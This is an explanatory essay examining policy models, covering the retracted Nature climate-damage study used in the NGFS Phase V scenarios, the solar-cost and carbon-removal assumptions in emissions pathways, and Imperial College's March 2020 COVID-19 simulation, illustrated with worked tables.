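The lags greatly affect the estimated loss. Suppose that one degree of warming cuts a region's growth by 1 percentage point in the same year and by half a point in each of the next ten. Growth then returns to normal, but output stays about 6 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. An analyst who counted only the first year would put the loss at 1 per cent.

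### Adoption in the Phase V scenarios

In the NGFS (2024) press release, NGFS chair Sabine Mauderer of the Bundesbank announced that the network had "significantly improved the accuracy of physical risk assessments". The estimated loss of world output in 2050 rose from 5 to 15 per cent under current policies, and from 2 to 7 per cent if the world reached net zero emissions by 2050. According to the overview issued with the scenarios (NGFS, 2024), most of the increase came from the persistence of climate shocks, which the lags measure. A year later, in *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*, Ju, Anz and colleagues (2025) called persistence "an unresolved question".

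Three European Central Bank staff, one of whom led the network's work on scenarios, explained the choice in *Understanding the economic losses from climate change*. Aerts, Stracca and Trzcinska compared published damage functions and found that one further degree of warming would reduce world output by 1 to 25 per cent, depending on the function. They favoured the new function because it was recent, used more data and covered more kinds of weather. They also wanted an estimate near the top of the range, since a risk assessment should err on the side of caution.

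Caution is a good reason to include a severe case in a stress test, which checks whether a bank would survive bad conditions, but caution, recency and breadth are not evidence that a damage function is accurate. The network had used the 95th percentile of the old function because the results seemed low, but it used the median of the new one. The "15 per cent" figure was therefore the median estimate from a function that the network had chosen partly because its estimates were high.

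By then, the function had passed one check, peer review at *Nature*. The function's developers also had ties to the network. PIK belonged to the consortium that built the scenarios, and Kotz and Wenz both co-wrote the manual, *NGFS Climate Scenarios Technical Documentation* (Richters, Kriegler and colleagues, 2024). Wenz had also co-written the previous damage function.

The estimate's effect on actual decisions is harder to establish. Supervisors in several countries base their stress tests on NGFS scenarios, but the tests listed in Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* all used earlier phases, which do not contain the retracted estimate. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada used Phase II, Singapore used Phase III, and Hong Kong and Japan used Phase IV. The news agency Fergana reported that the World Bank and the US government had used the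 paper's figures in planning.

### One country's data

Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, who wrote the first critique, found the error by removing one country at a time from the data and rerunning the analysis, according to the Daily Herald. Removing any country except Uzbekistan made only a slight difference. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss for 2100 fell from 62 to 23 per cent, and the loss for 2050 fell from 19 to 6 per cent. The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, gives the same figures in *Democrats love citing this one climate change study*.

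Statisticians call this check leave-one-out. The table applies it to five imaginary countries. Country E grew by 2.9 per cent, but its growth was wrongly entered as −7.1 per cent.

| Country | Temperature change (°C) | Recorded growth (%) | Estimated effect of 1 °C without this country |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 3.1 | −15.15 |
| B | −0.2 | 3.0 | −10.23 |
| C | 0.0 | 3.0 | −10.20 |
| D | +0.2 | 3.0 | −13.09 |
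| E | +0.4 | −7.1 | −0.15 |

With all five countries, one degree of warming appears to cut growth by 10.2 percentage points. The effect stays above 10 points if the analyst drops A, B, C or D, but almost vanishes without E. With the correct entry for E, the effect would be 0.2 points. A change this large tells the analyst which country's data to check, but those data may be correct, because a country with unusual weather can provide real information that no other country does. Dropping one country at a time can also miss an error that two countries share, because the error remains in the other country's data.

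The study's data for Uzbekistan were plainly wrong. Fergana reported that they showed output falling by almost 90 per cent in 2000 and some regions growing by more than 90 per cent in 2010. In World Bank figures for the past 40 years, the country's growth ranged from −0.2 to 7.7 per cent.

PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains the crash in Uzbekistan's data in 2000. The figures for 1995 to 1999 came from United Nations reports and were converted into local currency at the market exchange rate instead of at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices. From 2000 the data came from Uzbekistan's own statistical agency. Suppose a dollar trades for 100 units of a currency, but 20 units buy as much at home as a dollar buys in America. An income of 1,000 dollars at purchasing power parity is then 20,000 units, but converting it at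 the market rate gives 100,000. Switching from the wrong figure to the correct one would look like a fall of 80 per cent in a single year.

Long lags probably made the false crash distort the results more. The regression could match the crash with changes in five climate variables over eleven years, and any chance pattern among them would affect the coefficients for the whole world.

### Regions that move together

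The second critique came from Christof Schötz, a statistician at the Technical University of Munich who also works at PIK. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, examined the residuals, the part of each region's growth that the regression leaves unexplained. The correlation between residuals would be 0 if a country's regions were independent and 1 if they were copies of one another, in which case dividing the country into regions would add no information. Schötz found an average correlation of 0.65 across 26,545 pairs of regions.

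Kotz and colleagues had allowed for correlation between different years in the same region, which turned out to be close to zero, but not for correlation between regions. Ignoring correlation between regions can make an estimate look much more precise than it is. For estimating a country's average, 20 regions with a correlation of 0.65 provide only as much information as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.65), or about 1.5, independent regions. Less information is lost when the weather differs from region to region, but treating all 20 as independent will still make the uncertainty ranges too narrow.

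Schötz then reran the analysis, treating all the regions of a country in a given year as one block. In the original paper, the losses under high and low emissions became statistically distinguishable in 2049. In the rerun they remained indistinguishable until at least 2100, and average temperature, the most important variable in the paper, no longer had any significant coefficient. Including the climate variables had raised the share of variation in growth that the regression explained only from 25.5 to 29.1 per cent. Schötz concluded that the study does not provide the robust evidence that climate policy needs. This conclusion concerns what the data can show and leaves open how large the damage will be, since the wider range of estimates also includes heavier losses.

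The two faults compounded each other. A conversion error affecting all of Uzbekistan would appear in each of its regions, and the regression would treat each region as separate evidence.

### Why peer review missed it

PIK states that both the paper and the data went through peer review. The Daily Wire quotes the published review file, in which one anonymous reviewer found the argument fairly convincing but the results "unintuitively large", and still approved the paper. The reviewer was right to be suspicious, but to act on the suspicion would have had to run the code, which few journals expect of referees, and think of dropping countries one by one. According to Fergana, even Hsiang was surprised that such a small country could matter so much in such a large dataset.

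The tests in the paper could not have exposed the error either. Kotz and colleagues used significance tests and standard model-comparison criteria to choose the number of lags, but they applied them all to data that included the false crash. Their code and data were public, so the NGFS or any of its members could have run the leave-one-out test before November 2024.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and longtime critic of climate economics, alleges that *Nature* first learned of fatal flaws in the paper more than 18 months before the retraction (*A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*). If he is right, the journal knew about them several months before the network adopted the estimate.

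### The revision and the retraction

The researchers largely accepted both criticisms and posted a revised analysis on the day the first critique appeared. They corrected the Uzbek data and removed growth rates that spanned a change of data source. They also added a term for trends unrelated to climate and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The table combines PIK's figures with those in its *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025).

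| Mid-century estimate | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of income | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Annual loss, trillion dollars | 38 | 32 |
| Damage as a multiple of the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C | 6 | 5 |

The authors maintain that their main findings still hold with these numbers: the damage is substantial, costs more than preventing it, and falls hardest on poor regions. PIK adds that the revised estimate is less sensitive to Uzbekistan, because the result without that country now lies within the main range. This is weak reassurance, because the range starts at 6 per cent, the same figure that critics obtained by leaving Uzbekistan out of the original model.

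Hsiang objected that the revision changed the method as well as the data. Science does not work by "changing the setup of an experiment to get the answer you want", he said in a remark quoted by illuminem. Each change has a respectable purpose, and PIK says that all of them responded to points in the critiques. But the change from 19 to 17 per cent combines the effects of the corrected data and the added controls, so it cannot show how much of the original estimate depended on the error. Pielke, in *Too Big to Fail*, reads the first critique as showing that correcting the Uzbek data alone cuts the estimated damage in 2100 by about two thirds and leaves it statistically indistinguishable from zero.

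Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objection either, because regions in the same economic zone remain correlated however far apart they are. The authors replied that the correlations "decayed with distance". Schötz's figures from the original model support his objection: regions of the same country more than 1,000 kilometres apart had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.17 for closer regions in different countries. Most distant pairs are in different countries, so the average correlation across all pairs would fall with distance even if correlations within countries stayed high.

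*Nature* decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction, and the authors agreed to retract the paper. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they and the institute took full responsibility and promised to submit a new version for peer review.

Other evidence gives the paper some support. In *Climate economics isn't broken*, researchers at the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, report that their own projections, from different data, have the same sign and order of magnitude. That is useful, but too coarse to distinguish 6 from 19 per cent. They also describe a third objection, from Hopper at the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. Hopper argues that the effects should fade over the years, and that adding up so many lags at full strength exaggerated the damage.

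The NGFS kept the scenarios online throughout. On 22 August 2025 it was telling users on its Phase V page (NGFS, 2024) that the paper's revision had "limited impacts on results", although nobody had yet reviewed it. By November it had dropped the phrase and only warned users of the debate. On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) stressed that its scenarios are not forecasts, listed the outputs that the retraction does not affect and announced an independent scientific advisory committee. Its short-term scenarios and its estimates of damage from individual hazards, such as floods and cyclones, do not use the paper.

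When the network last updated its NGFS (2024) notice, on 24 September 2026, it still described the resubmission as planned. The Phase V dataset remained available for download with a warning, and the network promised new long-term scenarios, using a different method, by the end of the year.

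## Emissions pathways, solar costs and carbon removal

Besides a damage function, the central banks' scenarios contain pathways, which are year-by-year projections of energy use and emissions. These come from a second family of integrated assessment models, called process-based models, which start from a temperature limit and calculate the cheapest mix of power stations, fuels, vehicles and land use that stays within it. Cost-benefit models such as DICE instead weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the harm from warming. The UN climate panel, the IPCC, publishes process-based pathways, and national governments look to them when setting targets and drafting laws, according to Chatham House, a London policy institute.

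For years, most of these pathways assumed that solar power would get cheaper slowly and that a barely existing method of removing carbon dioxide from the air would grow enormously. Solar prices have since fallen faster than assumed. The carbon removal assumption concerns the middle of the century and later, so most of the evidence is still to come.

### What goes into a pathway

According to *The Value of BECCS in IAMs* (Köberle, 2019), the modeller supplies the cost of each technology, limits on how fast it can grow or how much of the market it can take, and a discount rate. Climate policy enters as a carbon tax or as a cap on total emissions over the period. Most of these models then find the combination of technologies with the lowest total cost.

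Suppose a country needs 100 terawatt-hours of low-carbon electricity a year. It can use gas plants that capture their carbon, at 60 dollars a megawatt-hour, or solar panels with batteries. The table shows the cheapest mix under four sets of assumptions about solar.

| Solar cost ($/MWh) | Cap on solar share | Solar (TWh) | Gas with capture (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | none | 0 | 100 |
| 59 | none | 100 | 0 |
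| 59 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| 30 | 30% | 30 | 70 |

Changing the assumed cost by 2 dollars switches the whole country from gas to solar. Once the modeller adds the cap, even halving the cost of solar changes nothing. Real models have many regions and technologies, so their results shift less abruptly. But modellers do cap wind and solar to keep the simulated grid stable, and *Environmental impact assessment for climate change policy* (2017) gives 30 per cent as an example.

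The discount rate affects when emissions fall. Suppose a company can avoid a tonne of emissions today for 60 dollars, or emit it and pay 200 dollars to remove it from the air in fifty years. The present cost of the later removal is 17 dollars at a discount rate of 5 per cent and 36 dollars at 3.5 per cent, so the cheapest plan is to wait. At 2 per cent the present cost rises to 74 dollars, and cutting now is cheaper. Köberle found that most modellers used rates between 3.5 and 5 per cent.

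### The backtest on solar power

Solar panels have become cheaper as manufacturers have made more of them. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by a roughly constant percentage. If that percentage is 20, a $100 panel will cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $33 after five.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, compared the models' solar projections with actual costs. They collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020, made by nine teams in the AMPERE model comparison project. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and every projection was below 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year. The table converts these rates into the 2020 cost of a system that cost 100 dollars in 2010.

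| | Fall per year | Cost in 2020 | Years for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | $77 | 26 |
| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | $54 | 11 |
| Actual | 15% | $20 | 4 |

Modellers widely used Wright's law, which predicts that costs fall as production grows. The error in their solar cost forecasts came largely from the limits they placed on it. In these models, cheaper solar leads to more building, which makes solar cheaper still, so without limits the modelled industry grows faster than any real one could. Modellers therefore capped growth and set floor costs, below which the cost could not fall. Way and colleagues knew of no empirical evidence for the floors, and actual costs had already fallen below several of them.

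Errors in such limits bias projections against solar. A cost floor that is too high keeps solar expensive in the model, while one that is too low has no effect because the projected cost never reaches it. Growth limits work the same way, and one that is too strict also raises costs because the modeled industry gains less experience.

Nine teams produced the 2,905 projections and shared many assumptions, so the errors are not independent. The projections also cover a single technology with an exceptional record, and Way and colleagues say the models did better on fossil fuels. Even so, every projection missed in the same direction, which is strong evidence of a common fault.

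Way and colleagues' own method applies Wright's law without cost floors and gives a margin of error. Earlier researchers had backtested it with about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, and the errors matched the stated margins up to 20 years ahead. In the solar backtest, Way and colleagues gave their method the actual figures for later construction, which the AMPERE teams did not have. But a forecast published in 2010 used a simpler version of Wright's law without this advantage, and its estimate of 2020 solar costs was still far more accurate than any of the models' projections.

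The choice of method can reverse the conclusion about policy. Way and colleagues used their method to estimate that replacing fossil fuels by about 2050 would save the world some 12 trillion dollars at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent and 5 trillion at 5 per cent, before counting any climate damage. The estimate covers costs up to 2070, but no one has tested the method over more than 20 years.

### How carbon removal entered the pathways

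In bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, or BECCS, crops or trees absorb carbon dioxide as they grow. Operators then burn or ferment them for energy, capture the carbon dioxide this releases and pump it underground. If the crops or trees grow back and the whole process emits little, BECCS produces energy while lowering the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

Carbon Brief's *Timeline* traces bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) in part to Kenneth Möllersten, a Swedish doctoral student who in 2000 was studying how paper mills could capture their emissions. He and Michael Obersteiner, who worked at a research institute in Austria, published the idea in *Science* in 2001. Obersteiner had been annoyed that 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide was the accepted climate target only because the models could not go lower. He meant BECCS as a backstop in case the climate proved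 more dangerous than expected, and thought governments should plan to meet their targets without it. He later said modellers had "misused" the concept by putting it into ordinary scenarios.

Modelling teams began using bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) around 2005. Newer estimates of climate sensitivity implied that the lowest existing scenarios gave at best an even chance of staying below 2 degrees, so researchers wanted lower ones. Detlef van Vuuren's team in the Netherlands published two in 2007, one without carbon removal that reached 2.9 watts per square metre of extra heating and one with removal that reached 2.6. An IPCC expert meeting chose the lower scenario for further research, and most other teams then added removal to their own models to reproduce it.

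By the IPCC's next report, most scenarios that limited warming to 2 degrees relied on carbon removal. Fuss, Canadell and colleagues (2014), in *Betting on negative emissions*, counted 116 scenarios consistent with that limit. In 101 of them, the world removes more carbon dioxide than it emits at some point after 2050. Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) removes 2 to 10 billion tonnes a year by 2050 in these scenarios. Over the century it often removes as much as 1,000 billion tonnes, which nearly doubles the 1,200 billion that the world could otherwise still emit.

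Models relied on BECCS partly because modellers had left out or restricted the alternatives. Köberle explains that, until recently, most models included only one other way of removing carbon, planting forests. When researchers added machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air, the use of BECCS fell by 20 to 37 per cent. Models with tighter caps on wind and solar also tended to use more BECCS for electricity, so undue pessimism about solar power made carbon removal look more necessary than it was.

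Plants using bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) removed 0.51 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of an international assessment of carbon dioxide removal (CDR). That was down from 0.61 million in 2023. The total came from three plants, all in the United States. The one in Illinois had stopped injecting for almost a year after fluid moved inside its storage reservoir. The count excludes plants that use captured carbon dioxide to extract more oil.

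Reaching 2 billion tonnes by 2050 would mean multiplying the 2025 amount by about 4,000, and reaching 10 billion would mean multiplying it by about 20,000. That is growth of 39 to 48 per cent a year for 25 years. Solar energy has grown 44 per cent a year for three decades, so some technologies can grow this fast. But solar power kept getting cheaper, whereas Way and colleagues report that carbon capture and storage has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Land is also a constraint. Chatham House notes that in the IPCC's 1.5-degree pathway with the most carbon removal, energy crops for BECCS cover 7.2 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of India.

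### Are the pathways forecasts?

Modellers reply that critics misread the pathways, which are conditional projections. Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues write in *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* (2026) that such scenarios "are not designed to be predictions of the future". Köberle adds that modelling groups had repeatedly warned against treating BECCS as a substitute for deep near-term cuts. In *Science* in 2016, Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called reliance on carbon removal an "unjust and high-stakes gamble". A letter in reply, included in Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to the trouble with negative emissions* (2016), objected that this description could sideline important options.

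The history of the 1.5 degree target partly supports the modellers. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) recounts that the UN climate conference asked for a report on the target in 2015, and that the IPCC delivered one in 2018 with a range of possible pathways. Negotiators had asked what it would take to meet the target, and a conditional projection is the right way to answer that.

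The reply works less well for solar costs. Way and colleagues found that projected solar costs were far too high even in the scenarios with the strongest policies and the fastest technical progress. Governments may have adopted weaker climate policies than the modellers assumed, but that can't explain the error. The models described the technology wrongly, and that description could have been tested all along.

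The main problem with carbon removal is that others use the pathways' results without mentioning that they depend on the assumed removal taking place. *The climate implications of failing to manage carbon*, a preprint, examines what happens to the IPCC's 1.5 degree pathways if carbon capture and removal fall short of the assumed amounts. The table gives the median year in which the world's net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero in the pathways with little or no overshoot of 1.5 degrees.

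| Shortfall in capture and removal | Median year of net zero |
|---|---|
| None | 2050 |
| 10% | 2053 |
| 20% | 2059 |
| 30% | 2092 |
| 40% or more | 2100, the last year covered |

A government that adopts 2050 as its target year has taken the date from the first row, and that date holds only if the removal happens. Most governments have not planned for it. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about a third of countries mention newer removal methods such as BECCS in their mid-century strategies. It puts the gap between national pledges and the most ambitious pathways at 5.2 billion tonnes of removal a year in 2050. *The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison to judge the pledges, so researchers too treat the pathways as a standard that countries ought to meet.

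The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which sets standards for corporate climate targets, filtered a set of scenarios and combined them into one benchmark for companies. In SBTi's *Documentation of cross sector pathway*, carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry fall by 41 per cent between 2020 and 2030. The benchmark also relies on 8 to 34 billion tonnes of removal by newer methods by mid-century, but a company can adopt the percentage without looking at that assumption.

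The modellers are right about what a pathway means, but the label protects users only if people who cite the numbers also state the conditions. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that decision-makers can either follow the pathways and risk being stuck with more warming if removal fails, or cut emissions faster now and keep their options open. Obersteiner had proposed something close to the second option in 2001.

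### Newer pathways

Solar projections have improved. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, compared about 570 scenarios from 13 models, taken from the database of the IPCC's latest assessment, with their own forecasts based on past trends. In 85 per cent of the scenarios, solar investment costs in 2040 were above the median forecast. Correcting the scenarios' outdated starting costs removed most of the gap. In several scenarios, the world has less solar capacity in 2040 than it has today. The scenarios also covered too narrow a range, and none fell in the lowest 15 per cent of the forecast distribution. Because the study compares two sets of projections, it can't show which is right about 2040. Farmer also helped develop the trend-based method.

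The IAMC, the modelling teams' consortium, now publishes criteria for checking scenarios against recent data and for flagging implausible near-term construction, such as more hydropower than known projects could supply. These checks should catch outdated inputs, but they can't test assumptions about 2050.

Eight global modelling teams ran their latest models under a common protocol for the new assessment of carbon removal. Gidden and colleagues concede that older scenario collections had become outdated, with rapid cuts starting in years that have already passed. Direct air capture appears in 96 per cent of the new global scenarios, up from 34 per cent in the previous edition. Half include biochar, a charcoal that stores carbon in soil, compared with only one of 630 scenarios in the previous edition. In the most ambitious scenarios, emission cuts provide about 84 per cent of the reduction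 in net emissions needed to reach net zero, and removal provides the rest. Warming still peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 degrees before falling.

The scenarios for the next round of climate-model experiments have shifted in a similar way. In IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, the highest emissions scenario is lower than before, and the lowest no longer keeps warming below 1.5 degrees. Every scenario that limits warming relies on carbon removal, with totals of 655 to 2,360 billion tonnes by 2150, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*.

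The assumption about removal can be tested early, in 2030. Edwards and colleagues report that in the most ambitious pathways, newer methods, including BECCS and biochar, together remove about 70 million tonnes that year. They removed 2 million in 2025, so the amount would have to double every year. Plants operating or under construction could remove 8.4 million tonnes a year by 2030 if they all worked as planned, but in recent years growth has been only 20 per cent of what developers projected.

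## The Imperial College epidemic simulation of March 2020

Evidence about an epidemic arrives within weeks, but it may not settle the main question about a model. In 2001, when foot-and-mouth disease spread through British livestock, epidemic models supported a policy of killing animals on farms next to infected ones, whether or not the animals looked ill. The slaughter killed more than six million animals before the outbreak ended. Many veterinarians argue that infections were already falling when the cull of neighbouring farms took effect, and that the cull was unnecessary. Modellers answer that the epidemic would have lasted longer without it. The two groups still disagree because nobody can observe the same epidemic without the cull.

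Neil Ferguson served on the government's scientific advisory group during the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak (*Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, 2023). In 2020 he led the COVID-19 team at Imperial College London. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Imperial published it on 16 March 2020, and the UK's first lockdown began on 23 March.

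### How the simulation works

The team adapted a program that it had built years earlier to plan for an influenza pandemic. The public version of the code has the name CovidSim. Simpler epidemic models divide a population into a few groups, such as people who can still catch the disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. CovidSim tracks every simulated person separately:

1. Spread simulated people over a map to match the real population density, and group them into households that match the census.
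2. Give them schools and workplaces of realistic size, at realistic commuting distances.
3. Infect some people from early January 2020 onwards, and adjust the number until simulated deaths match the recorded total for 14 March.
4. As the days pass, let infectious people pass on the virus at home, at school, at work or in chance encounters, which are likelier between people who live near each other.
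5. Decide by random draw, with odds that depend on age, which infected people go to hospital, need critical care or die.
6. Change the number of contacts in each setting to represent a policy, run everything again, and compare the deaths and the occupied beds.

The reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects. Ferguson and colleagues set its starting value at 2.4, based on the early growth of cases in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. On average, a person infects others 6.5 days after being infected. People vary widely in infectiousness. Under the distribution the team chose, about 44 per cent of infected people are less than a tenth as infectious as average, so a minority causes most of the spread.

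In the simulation, 4.4 per cent of infected people are hospitalised. Thirty per cent of those patients need critical care, and half of the people in critical care die. The overall fatality rate among infected people is 0.9 per cent, ranging from 0.002 per cent for children under ten to 9.3 per cent for people aged 80 and over.

Each policy is a set of assumptions about contacts and compliance.

| Measure | Who complies | Assumed change in contacts |
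|---|---|---|
| Home isolation with symptoms, 7 days | 70% | 75% fewer outside the household |
| Household quarantine, 14 days | 50% | 75% fewer in the community, twice as many at home |
| Distancing of over-70s | 75% | 50% fewer at work, 75% fewer elsewhere, 25% more at home |
| Distancing of everyone | All households | 25% fewer at work, 75% fewer in the community, 25% more at home |
| Closure of schools and universities | All schools, 75% of universities | 50% more at home for students' families, 25% more in the community |

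By 16 March the model had passed some checks. According to the University of Cambridge, journals had published and peer-reviewed the original code in 2005 and 2006, and the simulated contacts matched surveys of how people mix. But that code simulated influenza, and the new version still used some influenza evidence. The team doubled contacts in schools to reproduce the share of children who caught flu in past pandemics. They used British COVID-19 deaths up to 14 March to calibrate the model. Nobody had validated it for the new disease, and there was too little data to do so.

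### What the team projected

Ferguson and colleagues compared two strategies, mitigation and suppression. Mitigation slows the epidemic but lets it continue until enough people are immune. Suppression brings the reproduction number below 1, so that cases fall, and keeps it there until a vaccine is available. The table gives their results for a starting reproduction number of 2.4. The suppression figures cover two years. Their ranges come from varying the threshold for imposing the measures between 60 and 400 new critical care cases a week.

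| Strategy for Great Britain | Deaths | Peak critical care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No measures, no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Best mitigation: home isolation, household quarantine, distancing of over-70s | About 250,000 | Two thirds fewer |
| Suppression: home isolation, household quarantine, distancing of everyone | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 |
| Suppression: home isolation, distancing of everyone, closures | 12,000–53,000 | 1,200–5,700 |
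| Suppression: all four of these measures | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 |

Britain could provide about 5,000 critical care beds at most, so even the best form of mitigation would have overwhelmed its hospitals. Ferguson and colleagues thought this was perhaps their most significant conclusion.

Simple arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. In the simulation without measures, 81 per cent of the population catches the virus. If 1.3 per cent of those people (30 per cent of 4.4 per cent) need critical care, about 700,000 people out of 65 million need a bed for ten days each. With 5,000 beds, hospitals can admit 500 of them a day, so treating everyone would take almost four years, but the simulated epidemic peaks after about three months. Even if the team had overestimated the need for critical care fourfold, hospitals would have needed nearly a year to treat everyone.

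The simulation was more useful for comparing combinations of measures, but those results depended more heavily on the inputs. Without any measures, raising the reproduction number from 2.0 to 2.6 increased projected deaths by about a third, from 410,000 to 550,000. With home isolation, household quarantine and general distancing, the same change more than doubled them, from 47,000 to 110,000.

The estimate of 510,000 deaths was also less certain than it looked. The team gave a range of 0.4 to 1.4 per cent for the fatality rate. Even if every other input is right, that range implies about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths, assuming deaths rise in proportion to the rate.

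The report left out the economic and ethical side of the choice and warned that suppression might not succeed in the long term, but still concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". A conditional projection cannot support that conclusion by itself. The conclusion follows only if a government cares more about keeping hospitals within capacity than about the harm suppression would cause, which the team had not estimated. Ferguson later told the UK's COVID-19 inquiry that advisers should not campaign for particular policies, because scientists have "no more democratic right to determine policy than any other citizen".

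### What else reached ministers

Ferguson never met or corresponded with ministers during the pandemic. His team's results went to SPI-M-O, a committee of modellers, which reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). In *Core decision-making and political governance*, Hallett (2025), the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes SAGE as the main route by which scientific advice reached government, in the form of a consensus across disciplines. In a second statement (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), Ferguson said that Imperial was never SAGE's only source of advice and that no other country had consulted so many modelling groups.

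Two weeks before Imperial published its warning of half a million deaths, the modelling committee had warned of more than 500,000 in a report of 2 March, according to The Business Standard's *Johnson listened to his scientists but was slow to sound the alarm*. In a leaked paper of 9 March, described in Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020), Steven Riley urged the government to abandon mitigation. Riley was also at Imperial and co-wrote Report 9, so his paper was hardly independent of it. But the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) ran its own models, and LSHTM records that SPI-M and SAGE saw them in March alongside Imperial's.

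The SPI-M-O committee agreed its one-page *Consensus view on behavioural and social interventions* (2020) on the day Imperial published its report. Its members thought home isolation, household isolation and distancing for vulnerable people were very unlikely to keep critical care from being overwhelmed. They could not tell whether general social distancing would bring the reproduction number below 1. They expected that adding school closures would control the epidemic, and they wanted the government to adopt that combination as soon as practical. The government introduced advisory restrictions the same day, including self-isolation, household quarantine and social distancing.

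New hospital data changed the advice more than any new model did. Ferguson and colleagues explain that they had reached their conclusion about mitigation only in the previous few days. Earlier plans had assumed half the demand for critical care that the team now estimated, but patients in Italy and the UK were proving sicker than expected, and the National Health Service had become surer of how many beds it could add.

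Data on the spread of the virus were much worse. The BBC reports that the inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March, but that the government's scientists did not recommend abandoning it because they did not know how far the virus had spread. On 25 March, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) still described its planning figures as "scenarios and not forecasts" and said that no meaningful forecast was yet possible.

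Imperial also had not simulated the lockdown that followed, "contrary to popular perception", as Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) note in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*. Imperial's strictest package reduced contacts at work by only a quarter, whereas Ferguson and colleagues described a complete lockdown as one that also stops people going to work.

Imperial's model was one of two that had mostly shaped British policy, and its publication gave the public a memorable number. But the committee also had other models, the same estimate of deaths and the new hospital data, so it would probably have given much the same advice without Report 9.

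### Rerunning the code

Imperial did not release its code at first, so critics could not inspect the program behind its widely known estimate. The team then worked with Microsoft, GitHub and a Royal Society initiative to rebuild the program for publication. In June 2020 Stephen Eglen of Cambridge ran the public version for Codecheck, a service he had co-founded to test whether others can reproduce published computations.

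His output was identical to what Ferguson had obtained from the same code. Most of the values differed from those in Report 9's tables by less than 5 per cent. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* gives three reasons for the differences: the new code always produces the same output from the same random numbers, the population files had changed slightly, and the new results were averages of ten runs, while the original tables came from a single run.

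The results relied on one run, but Rice and colleagues found that different random numbers changed total deaths and demand for beds by only about 5 per cent and moved the peak by about five days.

Eglen reproduced the calculation but did not review the epidemiology, so his check did not test whether the calculation described COVID-19. He also ran a rebuilt program rather than the original. Another group of researchers later obtained the original code and reproduced the tables exactly, but only on one cloud computing system and not on an ordinary Linux machine.

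Programmers also checked the code for bugs, which is verification. The video game developer John Carmack spent some weeks on the code and said that most of the bugs he knew of were in parts that the COVID-19 runs did not use. Given these checks, coding errors are unlikely to explain the main results.

### Fitting the deaths that followed

Rice and colleagues, a team from Edinburgh that included an astrophysicist and a particle physicist, compared the simulation's deaths with the official count. Although they were outside the Imperial team, they had helped test the code before its release, and Ferguson gave them advice and data. They simulated Imperial's package of four measures starting in late March, set the simulation to produce about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, and then varied the reproduction number.

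The best fit came from a reproduction number (R) between 3.0 and 3.5, well above the 2.4 in Report 9 and outside the range of 2.0 to 2.6 that Imperial had tried. It also required the epidemic to start earlier. As a rough calculation, if each infected person infects R others after 6.5 days, infections double every 5.1 days when R is 2.4 but every 3.6 days when R is 3.5. Over two weeks, they grow about sevenfold at the lower value and fifteenfold at the higher one. Imperial's central value therefore overstated how much time the government had, and correcting it would have strengthened the case for acting quickly.

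Rice and colleagues say that the model "was independently validated and verified". Their comparison with deaths is better described as calibration, because they chose the reproduction number and the starting level to match the same deaths they then plotted against the simulation. They acknowledge that changing other inputs might also have fitted the data. They showed that the model could reproduce the first wave with plausible inputs, most of which nobody had in early March, but not that it would have predicted the wave.

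The paper also compares the model with evidence that the team had not used for fitting, and here the model did less well. In the best-fitting runs, about 10 per cent of the population caught the virus in the first wave, whereas antibody surveys found about 5 per cent. The surveys may have missed enough infections to explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that many deaths occurred in care homes, where a small number of infections can kill many people, but this would mean that the simulation put too many infections in the wider population.

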